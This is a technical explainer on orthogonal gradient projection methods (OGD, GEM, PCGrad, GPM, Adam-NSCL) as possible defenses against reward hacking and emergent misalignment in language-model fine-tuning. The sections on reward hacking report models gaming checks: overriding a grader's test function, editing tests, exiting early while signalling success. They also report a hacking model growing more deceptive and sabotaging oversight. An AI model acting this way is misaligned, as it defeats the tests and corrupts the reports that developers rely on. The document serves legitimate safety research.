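# Orthogonal gradient methods as a way to block unwanted behavior during fine-tuning

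## What are orthogonal gradient methods, and why use them against reward hacking?

Orthogonal gradient methods change the direction of each step in neural network training so that learning one thing disturbs something else as little as possible. Researchers developed them for networks that have to learn several tasks, where progress on one often damages another. Their possible use in AI safety is more recent. When developers fine-tune a language model (train it further after its initial training), the data and rewards they use have flaws, and the model can learn unwanted behavior from those flaws along with the intended skill. A method that separated the two within each training step would be valuable, if they can be separated.

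### The training step

Training begins with a loss, written $L(\theta)$: a number that is high when the network does badly on some data. Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the long list of adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. The gradient $g = \nabla L(\theta)$ is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. To lower the loss, the optimizer steps against the gradient:

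$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta g$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, is a small positive number.

Suppose two objectives, A and B, have gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$. A gradient descent step for A with a small step size $\eta$ changes the loss on B by about $-\eta\,(g_A \cdot g_B)$. The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The step also helps B when the dot product is positive and hurts B when it is negative. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) apply this test to pairs of training examples and call the positive case transfer and the negative case interference. If the dot product is zero, the gradients are orthogonal (at right angles), and a sufficiently small step for A barely changes the loss on B.

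Gradients are rarely orthogonal by luck, but a single formula makes them so. To remove from $g$ its component along a direction $v$, compute

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

For example, a network with only two weights might have gradients $g_A = (3, 1)$ and $g_B = (-1, 1)$. Their dot product is $-2$, so with a learning rate of 0.01, a step for A raises the loss on B by about 0.02. The formula with $v = g_B$ turns $g_A$ into $(2, 2)$, whose dot product with $g_B$ is zero, so the new step leaves the loss on B almost unchanged. It still lowers the loss on A by about 0.08, compared with about 0.10 for the original step.

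Real networks need protection along many directions at once. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) store a set of directions, make them perpendicular to one another, and subtract the gradient's component along each. The protected subspace contains all linear combinations of the stored directions, and the subtraction projects the gradient onto the space perpendicular to it. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) apply the same formula to two tasks at a time, and only when their gradients conflict.

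### Tasks in sequence and tasks at once

Catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an earlier ability when a network trains on something new, motivated most of this work. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports an example in a language model with 1.3 billion weights. Training on 400 billion tokens (word fragments) of code raised the model's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, from 12.2% to 25.0%. Further training on 150 billion tokens of mathematics lowered the score back to 12.2%. When the same amounts of code and mathematics were mixed in a single run, the model scored 29.3%.

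Training on the code and then on the mathematics is continual learning, where tasks arrive in sequence and the earlier data may no longer be available. The mixed run is multitask learning, where the network trains on all the tasks together. Farajtabar and colleagues explain that an ordinary gradient depends only on the current batch, so the step doesn't account for earlier tasks. They trained a small network on five versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the image pixels shuffled in a different fixed order. With ordinary gradient steps, accuracy on the first version ended at 60.6%, against 93.2% for a network that kept access to all the data. Orthogonal projection raised it to 79.5%, closing a little over half of the gap.

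In multitask learning, a projection method can use every task's gradient, computed afresh at each step. In continual learning, the trainer must save examples or directions from the old task before moving on. Fine-tuning a language model usually falls between the two. A developer can't rerun all of the original training, but can write a few hundred examples of some behavior, called a probe set, and compute their gradient whenever it is needed.

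### Fine-tuning by example and by reward

In supervised fine-tuning the trainer supplies prompts together with the desired answers, and each step makes those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and the scores determine which answers become more probable. Write $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the two losses side by side:

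$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{data}}\big[\log \pi(y|x)\big], \qquad L_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over fixed data in the supervised loss, and over answers the current model has just produced in the reinforcement learning loss. The factor $A$, the advantage, measures how much better an answer scored than other answers to the same prompt. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

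*DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to compute advantages. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers (64 in that work). The trainer scores each answer, subtracts the group's average score, and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the advantage. The full objective also limits how far one update can shift the probability of an answer. It usually includes a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model.

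Suppose one answer in a group of eight earns a reward of 1 and the other seven earn 0. The successful answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, and the others get about −0.4 each. The calculation uses only the rewards, regardless of how the answers earned them. If seven honest attempts at a hard problem fail and the eighth answer cheats, the cheating answer gets the +2.6. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that if all the answers in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero, so the group adds almost nothing to the gradient, however many of them are wrong.

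Reinforcement learning also makes a model forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a three-billion-weight language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings for each method. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning reached similar results on the new task only by losing older abilities. The researchers attribute the difference to sampling, because a model that trains on its own answers tends to find solutions close to where it started. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports the same pattern on scientific questions, though reinforcement learning adapted more slowly. Orthogonal methods were designed to prevent forgetting, so their results in supervised fine-tuning may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where there is less forgetting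 to prevent. Milder forgetting doesn't protect against exploits, since a model can keep all its old abilities and still learn to cheat.

Much fine-tuning of either kind changes only a small part of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, beside it, so that the layer computes with $W_0 + BA$. The matrix $B$ starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. The rank, which is the number of columns in $B$, sets how much the addition can express. On GPT-3, whose layers are 12,288 wide, a rank of one or two was enough. Freezing $W_0$ shortens the gradient vectors that a projection method has to store and process, though the model's behavior can still change because the added term can alter any output.

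Reinforcement learning seems to need very little of this capacity. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on mathematics rewards even at rank one. It attributes this to each answer yielding roughly one bit of information, which is whether the answer was right. Ten thousand problems with 32 answers each would give about 320,000 bits, while a rank-one LoRA on an eight-billion-weight model has about three million adjustable numbers. This capacity argument does not imply that such a small update splits neatly into a part for the skill and a part for the exploit.

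### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

A model hacks its reward when it earns a high score without doing the intended task. The score used in training is the proxy reward, and the true reward measures what the designers wanted. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that in software engineering, the proxy is typically a set of hidden tests that run on the model's code. Known hacks include deleting or editing the tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, and ending the program early while signaling success. Some models have searched the project's files for the official fix.

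*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* provides a simple example. Qwen3-4B solves programming problems, and the grader judges each solution by calling a function that contains the tests. The submitted code can define a function with the same name, which replaces the real tests. If the model writes a version that checks nothing, it gets the full reward for a wrong solution.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a training run on mathematics problems in which the two rewards diverged widely. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a loophole present raised the proxy reward to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward, measured with the loophole closed, peaked at about 0.5 and had dropped to zero after two passes through the data.

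A reward hack can be very rare in the starting model and still become common during training. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs on programming problems and noted the step at which half of the sampled answers were hacks. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach that point sooner. Changing the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem or the learning rate considerably changed when the same starting model reached it. This kind of hacking therefore depends heavily on the course of training, which makes the training step a natural place to intervene.

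The usual defenses have known weaknesses. A developer can close the loopholes, but that gets harder as environments grow more complex and realistic. A developer can also subtract reward whenever a monitor detects a hack, but the model may then learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. A projection would leave the reward unchanged and alter what the model learns from it. Because the incentive to cheat remains, training is likely to keep pushing the model toward the exploit along any direction the projection doesn't block.

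The other danger is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad data behaves badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model also began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned the same model on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Most of the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning, but Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. In their experiments, a model that learned to reward hack on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight,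 but it did not become broadly misaligned.

Emergent misalignment can also persist after further training appears to remove it. Wang and colleagues found that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried the same approach with up to 10,000 examples. Their models passed the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for output formatted as a Python string, which resembled the original training data. Any method for preventing emergent misalignment also has to pass tests with such cues.

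### The analogy, and three uses of projection

The case for using orthogonal gradient methods against reward hacking rests on an analogy with continual learning. If these methods can keep training on one task from disturbing another, perhaps they can keep training on a flawed reward from teaching the exploit. Farajtabar and colleagues expected uses beyond continual learning, wherever training should interfere little with what a network has learned. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues make the link to safety explicit in *Selective Generalization*, where they say misaligned generalization can be treated as catastrophic forgetting of alignment. They add that preserving alignment may differ meaningfully from preserving performance on a narrow task, the focus of most continual learning research.

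Reward hacking is less directly analogous to forgetting, because the exploit is mostly a new behavior the model learns rather than an old one it loses. This difference affects how one would use a projection, which can be done in three ways.

To preserve a behavior, the trainer builds the protected subspace from examples of what the model already does well, then removes the component of every update that lies in that subspace. For example, Azarbal and colleagues project the gradients of a new task to be orthogonal to the gradients on a small set of well-behaved answers. The trainer can do this without knowing what might go wrong.

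To block a behavior, the trainer uses the same formula but builds the subspace from examples of the exploit. Let $v$ be the gradient of the supervised loss on answers that cheat. A step against $v$ makes cheating more likely, so an update does harm when its gradient has a positive dot product with $v$. When the goal is to preserve a behavior, a negative dot product is the harmful one. Removing the gradient's whole component along $v$ keeps the exploit at its present probability, to a first approximation. That may be enough if the starting model almost never cheats. But the trainer needs examples of the hack, or a good imitation of it, before it spreads.

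To confine learning, the trainer instead keeps only the part of each update that lies inside a trusted subspace. Deng, Huang and colleagues derive this subspace from a short period of supervised training on clean data, then restrict reinforcement learning to it. Their method needs no examples of the exploit, but the clean data must cover the directions in which the model still has useful things to learn, because the projection discards everything else.

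## How does each method change a training step?

Orthogonal gradient methods act after the trainer computes a gradient and before the optimizer applies it. They differ in what they store from the old task and in which weight changes they rule out. The earlier two-weight example shows most of these differences. Let the new task's gradient again be $g = (3, 1)$, and suppose the method has stored one gradient from the old task, either $(1, 1)$ or $(-1, 1)$.

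The dot product of $g$ with $(1, 1)$ is 4, so the tasks agree, while its dot product with $(-1, 1)$ is −2, so they conflict. In both cases, the new task's own loss falls at a rate of $g \cdot g = 10$ per unit of learning rate.

### Orthogonal gradient descent

Farajtabar and colleagues designed orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) for a trainer who loses access to the old data once the new task begins. When training on a task ends, the algorithm runs some of that task's examples through the network and computes a gradient for each. It uses the gradient of the network's output, where many related methods use the gradient of the loss. A classifier computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Let $f_k$ be the logit for class $k$ and $a_k$ the probability the network gives that class, and let $y_k$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Then

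$$\nabla L = \sum_k (a_k - y_k)\,\nabla f_k$$

Once the network classifies an example correctly and with confidence, every factor $a_k - y_k$ is close to zero, so the loss gradient almost vanishes, but the output gradients need not shrink. A short gradient does no harm by itself, because the projection formula ignores the length of a stored vector. But an average of loss gradients over many examples comes mostly from the few that the network handles badly, so it contains little information about the ones it handles well.

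A task with $n$ examples and $c$ classes has $n \times c$ output gradients. Farajtabar and colleagues kept far fewer. They stored one per example, for the logit of the correct class, and used 200 examples per task, beyond which they found diminishing returns. Before storing a gradient, the algorithm subtracts its components along the directions already in store (the Gram–Schmidt procedure), so the stored directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are all perpendicular to one another. Each step on the new task then uses

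$$\tilde g = g - \sum_i \frac{g \cdot v_i}{v_i \cdot v_i}\, v_i$$

Because the $v_i$ are perpendicular, the order of the subtractions makes no difference.

In the two-weight network, a stored gradient of $(-1, 1)$ gives a step of $(2, 2)$ as before, and the new task keeps 8 of its 10 units of progress. A stored gradient of $(1, 1)$ changes the step to $(1, -1)$. The new task then keeps only 2 of its 10 units, and the old task loses an improvement that the ordinary step would have given it.

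Storage is the main burden, because each stored direction contains one number per trainable weight. The digit classifier in these experiments had about 90,000 weights, so 200 gradients took roughly 18 million numbers per task, and the total grows with each new task. For a language model with eight billion weights, 200 gradients would take 1.6 trillion numbers. For a rank-one LoRA with three million trainable weights, they would take 600 million, which is manageable. The stored gradients also become less accurate as the weights change, because they were computed at the end of the old task.

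The projection that Azarbal and colleagues used in 2025 applies the same idea to language models.

### Gradient episodic memory and its averaged version

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) had earlier proposed storing examples instead of gradients. Its method, GEM, divides a fixed memory budget equally among the tasks and fills each share with the last examples seen from that task. At every step, GEM computes the gradient $g$ on the current batch and a gradient $g_k$ on the stored examples of each earlier task $k$. It then requires that the step not increase the loss on any earlier task's stored examples. For a small step, this means that the gradient it applies, $\tilde g$, must satisfy $\tilde g \cdot g_k \ge 0$ for every earlier task $k$.

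If $g$ already satisfies this for every earlier task, GEM uses it unchanged. If not, GEM looks for the nearest vector that does:

$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \tilde g - g \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde g \cdot g_k \ge 0 \ \text{ for every earlier task } k$$

This is a quadratic program, meaning a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. As written it has one unknown per weight, or 1.1 million for the image classifier that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An equivalent form, the dual problem, has one unknown $v_k$ per earlier task, so at most 19 in a sequence of 20 tasks. Its solution gives

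$$\tilde g = g + \sum_k v_k\, g_k, \qquad v_k \ge 0$$

GEM therefore adds just enough of each old task's gradient to cancel the conflict, and nothing for a task whose constraint is more than satisfied. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also found it useful to add a small constant to each $v_k$, which shifts the step toward improving the old tasks.

GEM does not change the step $(3, 1)$ when $(1, 1)$ is in memory. If $(-1, 1)$ is in memory instead, $v_1 = 1$ and the step becomes $(2, 2)$, as in OGD.

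Taken literally, the formulas in the original 2017 GEM paper do the reverse of what its text describes. They would leave the gradient $(3, 1)$ unchanged when it conflicts with $(-1, 1)$, and would change it to $(1, -1)$ when it agrees with $(1, 1)$. An implementation based on that paper could therefore have the wrong signs. *A Fixed Version of Quadratic Program in Gradient Episodic Memory* (2021) points out problems in the derivation of the dual and gives a corrected update.

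Solving the small quadratic program takes little computation. According to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, the bottleneck is computing a gradient for every earlier task at every step. On 20 shuffled versions of the digit task, GEM took 77 seconds of processor time, compared with 11 for ordinary training.

*Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM* (Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues, 2018) removed that bottleneck by replacing all the constraints with one. Averaged GEM, or A-GEM, draws a random batch from the pooled memories of all earlier tasks and computes a single reference gradient $g_{\text{ref}}$. If $g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}$ is negative, it removes the component of $g$ along $g_{\text{ref}}$; otherwise it leaves $g$ unchanged. This adds one gradient computation and a couple of dot products, however many tasks came before. With a single old task, A-GEM and GEM impose the same constraint, apart from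 the randomness of the batch.

GEM and A-GEM can differ once there are two earlier tasks. Suppose the two-weight network has learned two tasks, with gradients $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$. The new gradient $(3, 1)$ conflicts only with the first. Removing that conflict gives $(2, 2)$, which conflicts with the second task, with a dot product of −2. Any nonzero step that satisfied both constraints would raise the new task's loss, so GEM returns the zero vector and learning stops. OGD stops too, because the two old gradients are independent and already span the two-dimensional space. A-GEM averages the old gradients to $(0, -0.5)$, removes the new gradient's conflict with that average, and steps along $(3, 0)$. The new task's loss then falls at a rate of 9, compared with 10 for the original gradient. The first old task's loss rises at a rate of 3 and the second's falls at a rate of 3, so their average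 doesn't change.

Real networks have far more than two weights, so a complete standstill is much less likely, but the trade-off remains. Chaudhry and colleagues say that GEM protects better against the worst forgetting on any one task, while A-GEM achieves better average accuracy, because GEM may rule out a step that would have helped the old tasks on average. For a developer trying to preserve a language model's good behavior, constraining only the average seems more dangerous. If a probe set pools many kinds of good behavior, training could erode one of them, perhaps a rare and important one, as long as the others improved enough to compensate.

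### One-sided and two-sided constraints

OGD requires $\tilde g \cdot v = 0$ for every stored direction $v$, a two-sided constraint that prevents movement either way along $v$. GEM and A-GEM use a one-sided constraint, requiring only that the dot product not be negative, so the network can still improve on old tasks.

This freedom can help GEM improve performance on earlier tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato measured backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks caused by later training. They trained a network on 20 versions of the digit task, each with the images rotated by a different angle, in one pass through the data. Ordinary training gave a final average accuracy of 53% and a backward transfer of −8 percentage points. GEM reached 86% with a backward transfer of +5 points, so on average the network was better at the old tasks after learning the later ones.

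A two-sided constraint has a different advantage, at least when it acts on outputs as in OGD. It holds the network's answers where they were, so it doesn't depend on the stored loss being a good measure of what the developer wants. A one-sided constraint allows any change that lowers the loss on the stored examples, including one that only fits those examples more closely. Farajtabar and colleagues compared OGD with A-GEM and got mixed results. On the first of the five shuffled digit tasks, A-GEM ended at 85.5% accuracy and OGD at 79.5%. When the ten digits were split into five tasks of two digits each, OGD ended at 98.6% on the first task and A-GEM at 92.9%. The methods also differ in whether they use output or loss gradients and whether they compute them once or repeatedly, so neither result isolates the effect of the constraint.

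The choice matters more when the aim is to block a behavior, because the harmful updates are then the ones that agree with the stored gradient. If the gradient $v$ on answers that cheat is $(1, 1)$, GEM leaves a training gradient of $(3, 1)$ unchanged because their dot product is positive. A developer who filled GEM's memory with examples of an exploit would therefore be protecting the exploit. Blocking it requires reversing the constraint to $\tilde g \cdot v \le 0$, which is the rule that the misprinted GEM formulas implement.

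| Constraint | Step when the stored vector is (1, 1) | Step when it is (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided, as in OGD | (1, −1) | (2, 2) |
| One-sided, to preserve, as in GEM | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| One-sided, to block | (1, −1) | (3, 1) |

The two-sided rule needs no change of sign. With $v = (-1, 1)$, however, the ordinary step would make cheating less likely, and the two-sided rule cancels that improvement, which a one-sided rule would keep. The one-sided rule needs the correct sign of $v$. This is easy to get for a supervised loss on known examples, but harder for a direction found by other means, such as a singular vector, whose sign is arbitrary.

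### PCGrad

The methods so far favor the old tasks, in that the new task has to adjust to them. Projecting conflicting gradients, or PCGrad, treats all tasks alike, because Yu and colleagues built it for multitask learning. At each step the algorithm computes one gradient per task. It takes the first task's gradient and goes through the other tasks in random order. Whenever the dot product with another task's original gradient is negative, it removes the component along that gradient:

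$$g_i \leftarrow g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{g_j \cdot g_j}\, g_j \quad \text{if } g_i \cdot g_j < 0$$

It does the same for every other task, adds up the altered gradients, and passes the sum to the optimizer. It carries nothing over between steps and adds no settings to tune. Each step requires a separate gradient for each task and a dot product for each ordered pair of tasks, or 2,450 dot products for 50 tasks.

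If two tasks have gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, the gradients don't conflict, so PCGrad adds them. The gradients $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ do conflict, so PCGrad changes the first to $(2, 2)$ and the second to $(-0.4, 1.2)$, for a total of $(1.6, 3.2)$. The plain sum of the original gradients is $(2, 2)$. Both totals improve the first task at a rate of 8. The second task makes no progress under the plain sum but improves at a rate of 1.6 under PCGrad.

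With two conflicting tasks, the projection is equivalent to changing the weight on each loss. Yu and colleagues show that the total is a weighted sum of the original gradients, with weights

$$1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{g_1 \cdot g_1} \quad \text{and} \quad 1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{g_2 \cdot g_2}$$

In the example these are 1.2 and 2, so the task with the smaller gradient gets the larger increase. This keeps a task with large gradients from outweighing the others.

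With three or more tasks, the order of the projections matters. Suppose the other two gradients are $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -2)$. Projecting in that order turns $(3, 1)$ into $(2, 2)$ and then into $(2.4, 1.2)$, which again conflicts with the first. The opposite order gives $(2, 2)$, which conflicts with the second. GEM would return zero here. PCGrad returns a step that satisfies only one of the constraints, and because the order is random, which task is harmed varies over time. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), which proposes a competing method, notes that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to analyze in general. It also suggests, because the random order is important, that removing the conflicting part may not always be the right idea.

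PCGrad clearly helped in reinforcement learning, although with simulated robots and not language models. Yu and colleagues tested it on Meta-World, a benchmark in which a robot arm pushes, opens or picks up objects. With PCGrad, a single network learned all ten tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 tasks in the larger one. Without it, the same learning algorithm learned fewer than half the tasks in either set. Training a separate network for each task eventually worked as well as PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger. A variant of PCGrad that changed only the length of the update, not its direction, did much worse.

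Every reward in that experiment stood for a task the researchers wanted the robot to learn, so the conflict was between good objectives. In reward hacking, the problem is within a single reward. To use PCGrad, the developer has to add a second objective, such as the loss on a set of honest solutions, so that there is another gradient to compare with the reward's. PCGrad then also trains on the honest solutions, so any benefit might come from that extra training rather than from correcting the reward's gradient. To tell the two effects apart, an experiment would need a control run that trains on the sum of the two losses.

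### Null-space methods

OGD, GEM and PCGrad treat the weights as one long vector and pay no attention to how the network uses them. Null-space methods rely on the fact that most of a network's weights sit in linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input $x$, a list of $n$ numbers, by a weight matrix $W$ to get the output $Wx$. If training changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the new output is

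$$(W + \Delta W)\,x = Wx + \Delta W x$$

When $\Delta W x = 0$, the output on $x$ stays exactly the same, however large $\Delta W$ is. The changes that satisfy this for every stored input form the null space.

*Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) extends this from one layer to a whole network. The first layer receives the stored data itself, so if its weight change maps that data to zero, its output stays the same. The nonlinear function that follows then also gives the same output, so the second layer receives the same inputs as when the old task ended. The second layer's weight change maps those inputs to zero, so its output stays the same too. The same argument applies to every later layer and to each training step. OGD can keep the network's outputs on the stored data unchanged only for very small steps, because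 the output of a deep network is not a linear function of all its weights at once.

The argument covers only the weights in linear layers, but a network usually has a few other trainable parameters. In *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, Saha, Garg and Roy (2021) left out of their networks the constants that layers normally add to their outputs. They also trained the normalization layers, which rescale activations, on the first task only. Wang and colleagues let normalization layers change but penalized the changes. A developer applying the idea to a language model would have to freeze or protect every trainable part outside the linear layers.

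Saha and colleagues use the relation between a layer's gradient and its input. For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^\top$, where $\delta$ is the error signal coming back from the next layer, so every row of the gradient is a multiple of the input $x$. A gradient from old data therefore lies within the span of the old inputs, and a method can protect a layer by working in the space of its inputs. Storing a protected direction takes only $n$ numbers, the length of $x$, whereas OGD stores one number for each weight in the network.

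The two-weight network can serve as a layer with two inputs and one output. If the current input is $(3, 1)$ and the error signal is 1, the gradient is again $(3, 1)$. With a stored input of $(1, 1)$, the projection gives $(1, -1)$. If the weights are $(2, 1)$, the output on the stored input is 3. A step with a learning rate of 1, which is unusually large, changes the weights to $(1, 2)$, and the output is still 3. If the stored input is $(-1, 1)$ instead, the projection gives $(2, 2)$. OGD takes the same steps here, because the gradient of a single linear unit's output is the input itself. Null-space methods are therefore two-sided, meaning that they keep the output on a stored input from rising or falling, even when the change would be an improvement.

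Projecting updates away from stored activations can block wanted changes along with unwanted ones. If a developer stored the activations from transcripts in which a model cheats, the projection would freeze each layer's response to those activations. That would keep the model from becoming more likely to cheat in those situations, but it would also keep it from learning to behave better in them.

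### Orthogonal weights modification

The earliest of the null-space methods here is orthogonal weights modification (OWM), which Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Continuous Learning of Context-dependent Processing in Neural Networks*, proposed before OGD appeared. For each layer, OWM maintains a projector, a matrix that removes the part of any vector lying along the stored inputs. If the columns of $A$ are those inputs, the projector is

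$$P = I - A\,(A^\top A + \alpha I)^{-1} A^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Each step multiplies the ordinary weight change by $P$.

The small constant $\alpha$ keeps the inverse computable when the inputs are nearly redundant, but it also lets the output on stored inputs drift a little with each step. In the two-weight example with a stored input of $(1, 1)$, setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 turns $(3, 1)$ into about $(1.10, -0.90)$ instead of $(1, -1)$.

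OWM doesn't need to keep $A$. After a task it passes the data through the network once more and updates $P$ one batch at a time:

$$k = \frac{P \bar x}{1 + \bar x^\top P \bar x}, \qquad P \leftarrow P - k\, \bar x^\top P$$

Here $\bar x$ is the mean input of the batch, and $P$ starts as $I/\alpha$. The recursion gives the projector above multiplied by $1/\alpha$, a constant that the learning rate can absorb. Each layer stores one $n \times n$ matrix, regardless of how much data has been processed, and the computation for each neuron grows with the square of its number of inputs. Using batch means reduces computation, but the projector then protects an individual input only to the extent that it lies in the span of those means.

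Zeng and colleagues used OWM to train a classifier on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one category at a time. It reached 75.2% accuracy, compared with 78.3% when it learned all categories together and 4.3% with ordinary training in sequence. OWM trained only the classifier, which sat on top of a pre-trained network that converted each picture into a list of features. This setup favors the method because the inputs to the classifier's lowest layer never change. OWM did less well on deeper networks in which every layer was trained. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, Saha and colleagues measured 50.9% accuracy and heavy forgetting with OWM, compared with 72.5% accuracy for their own method.

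*Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Continual Learning* (2022) reports that OWM's derivation contains an error and that a corrected version was significantly more accurate. Wang and colleagues add that the inaccuracy due to $\alpha$ accumulates over successive updates.

### Choosing the subspace with a singular value decomposition

A strict null space rarely exists in practice. A layer with $n$ inputs has only $n$ independent input directions, and a few thousand varied examples usually have some component along each. Protecting all of these directions would leave none free for training. But the stored inputs are much stronger along some directions than others, and a singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks the directions by strength.

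The stored inputs form the columns of a matrix $R$, which the SVD factors as $R = U \Sigma V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions in the input space, and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, the singular values, measure how far the inputs extend along each direction. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the inputs' squared lengths, so each one is its direction's share of that total.

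Suppose the stored inputs are $(2, 2)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0.1, -0.1)$. The direction $(1, 1)$ accounts for 10 of their total squared length of 10.02, or 99.8%, and the direction $(1, -1)$ accounts for the remaining 0.02. Protecting both directions would block all learning. Protecting only $(1, 1)$ turns the gradient $(3, 1)$ into $(1, -1)$, and a step along this new gradient does not change the outputs on the first two inputs. With a learning rate of 0.01, the output on the third input changes by 0.002.

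Gradient projection memory (GPM), the method of Saha and colleagues, works in this way. After the first task, it passes a random sample of the training data through the network, collects the inputs to each layer, and computes the SVD. It keeps the smallest number of leading directions that account for a chosen share of the total, such as 95% or 99%, and stores them as the columns of a matrix $M$. On the next task, every step replaces the layer's gradient $G$ with

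$$\tilde G = G - G M M^\top$$

When that task ends, GPM removes the part of the new inputs that $M$ already covers, computes an SVD of the remainder, and adds enough new directions to reach the chosen share again. Because this happens only once per task, it took just 0.2% to 6% of the training time in three of the four experiments. It took 30% in the fourth, where each task was short.

Wang and colleagues' method, Adam-NSCL, starts from the other end of the ranking. It keeps no inputs, only a running average of their products, called the uncentered covariance:

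$$C = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i x_i^\top$$

The covariance is enough because of an identity. For any weight change, the average squared change in the layer's output is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert \Delta W x_i \rVert^2 = \text{trace}\,(\Delta W\, C\, \Delta W^\top)$$

so a change that $C$ maps to zero leaves the output on every past input as it was. For a layer 12,288 inputs wide, as in GPT-3, $C$ has about 151 million entries, whether it summarizes a hundred examples or a billion.

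After each task, Adam-NSCL computes the SVD of $C$ and forms a matrix $U_2$ from the directions whose singular values are at most, say, 10 times the smallest. The Adam optimizer (a common refinement of gradient descent) proposes a weight change $D$, and the method applies only $D\, U_2 U_2^\top$, the part along directions the old inputs hardly use. In the example with three stored inputs, the singular values of $C$ differ by a factor of 500, so a threshold of 10 selects only $(1, -1)$, and the result matches GPM's. Confining updates to a subspace, as Adam-NSCL does, is the same operation as removing the complementary subspace, as GPM does. Deng and colleagues' method for reward hacking also confines updates to a subspace, but it derives that subspace from clean training data rather than from the directions old inputs hardly use.

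An approximate null space no longer keeps the output exactly fixed. By the identity above, the average squared disturbance can be as large as the biggest singular value in $U_2$ times the squared size of the weight change, so it grows as training goes on. *LibContinual* (2025), a software library of continual learning methods, describes Adam-NSCL's updates as strictly avoiding interference, which is true only of an exact null space. Wang and colleagues measured an average loss on earlier tasks of 1.6 percentage points across ten CIFAR-100 tasks and 6 points across 25 tasks from TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs.

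Ranking directions by singular value can also leave safety behaviors unprotected. A singular value measures how much of the stored activations lies along a direction, which may differ from how much a behavior depends on that direction. If only a few probe examples use a direction, it can go unprotected even if the model's refusal of a dangerous request depends on it. The developer can reduce this risk by choosing the probe set carefully, or by also protecting directions with smaller singular values, which leaves less room for learning.

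### Recent null-space methods

Recent null-space methods build the restriction into the trainable weights. *Learning in the Null Space* (2026) writes each layer's change as a product $UV$. The matrix $U$ contains the directions with small singular values and stays frozen while $V$ is trained. The change can't leave the chosen subspace, so training doesn't require projecting every gradient. This resembles a LoRA with one of its two matrices fixed in advance, so it would be easy to add to existing fine-tuning software. *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance with Self-Supervision* (2025) extends the covariance approach to class-incremental learning, where the network must also tell apart classes learned in different tasks.

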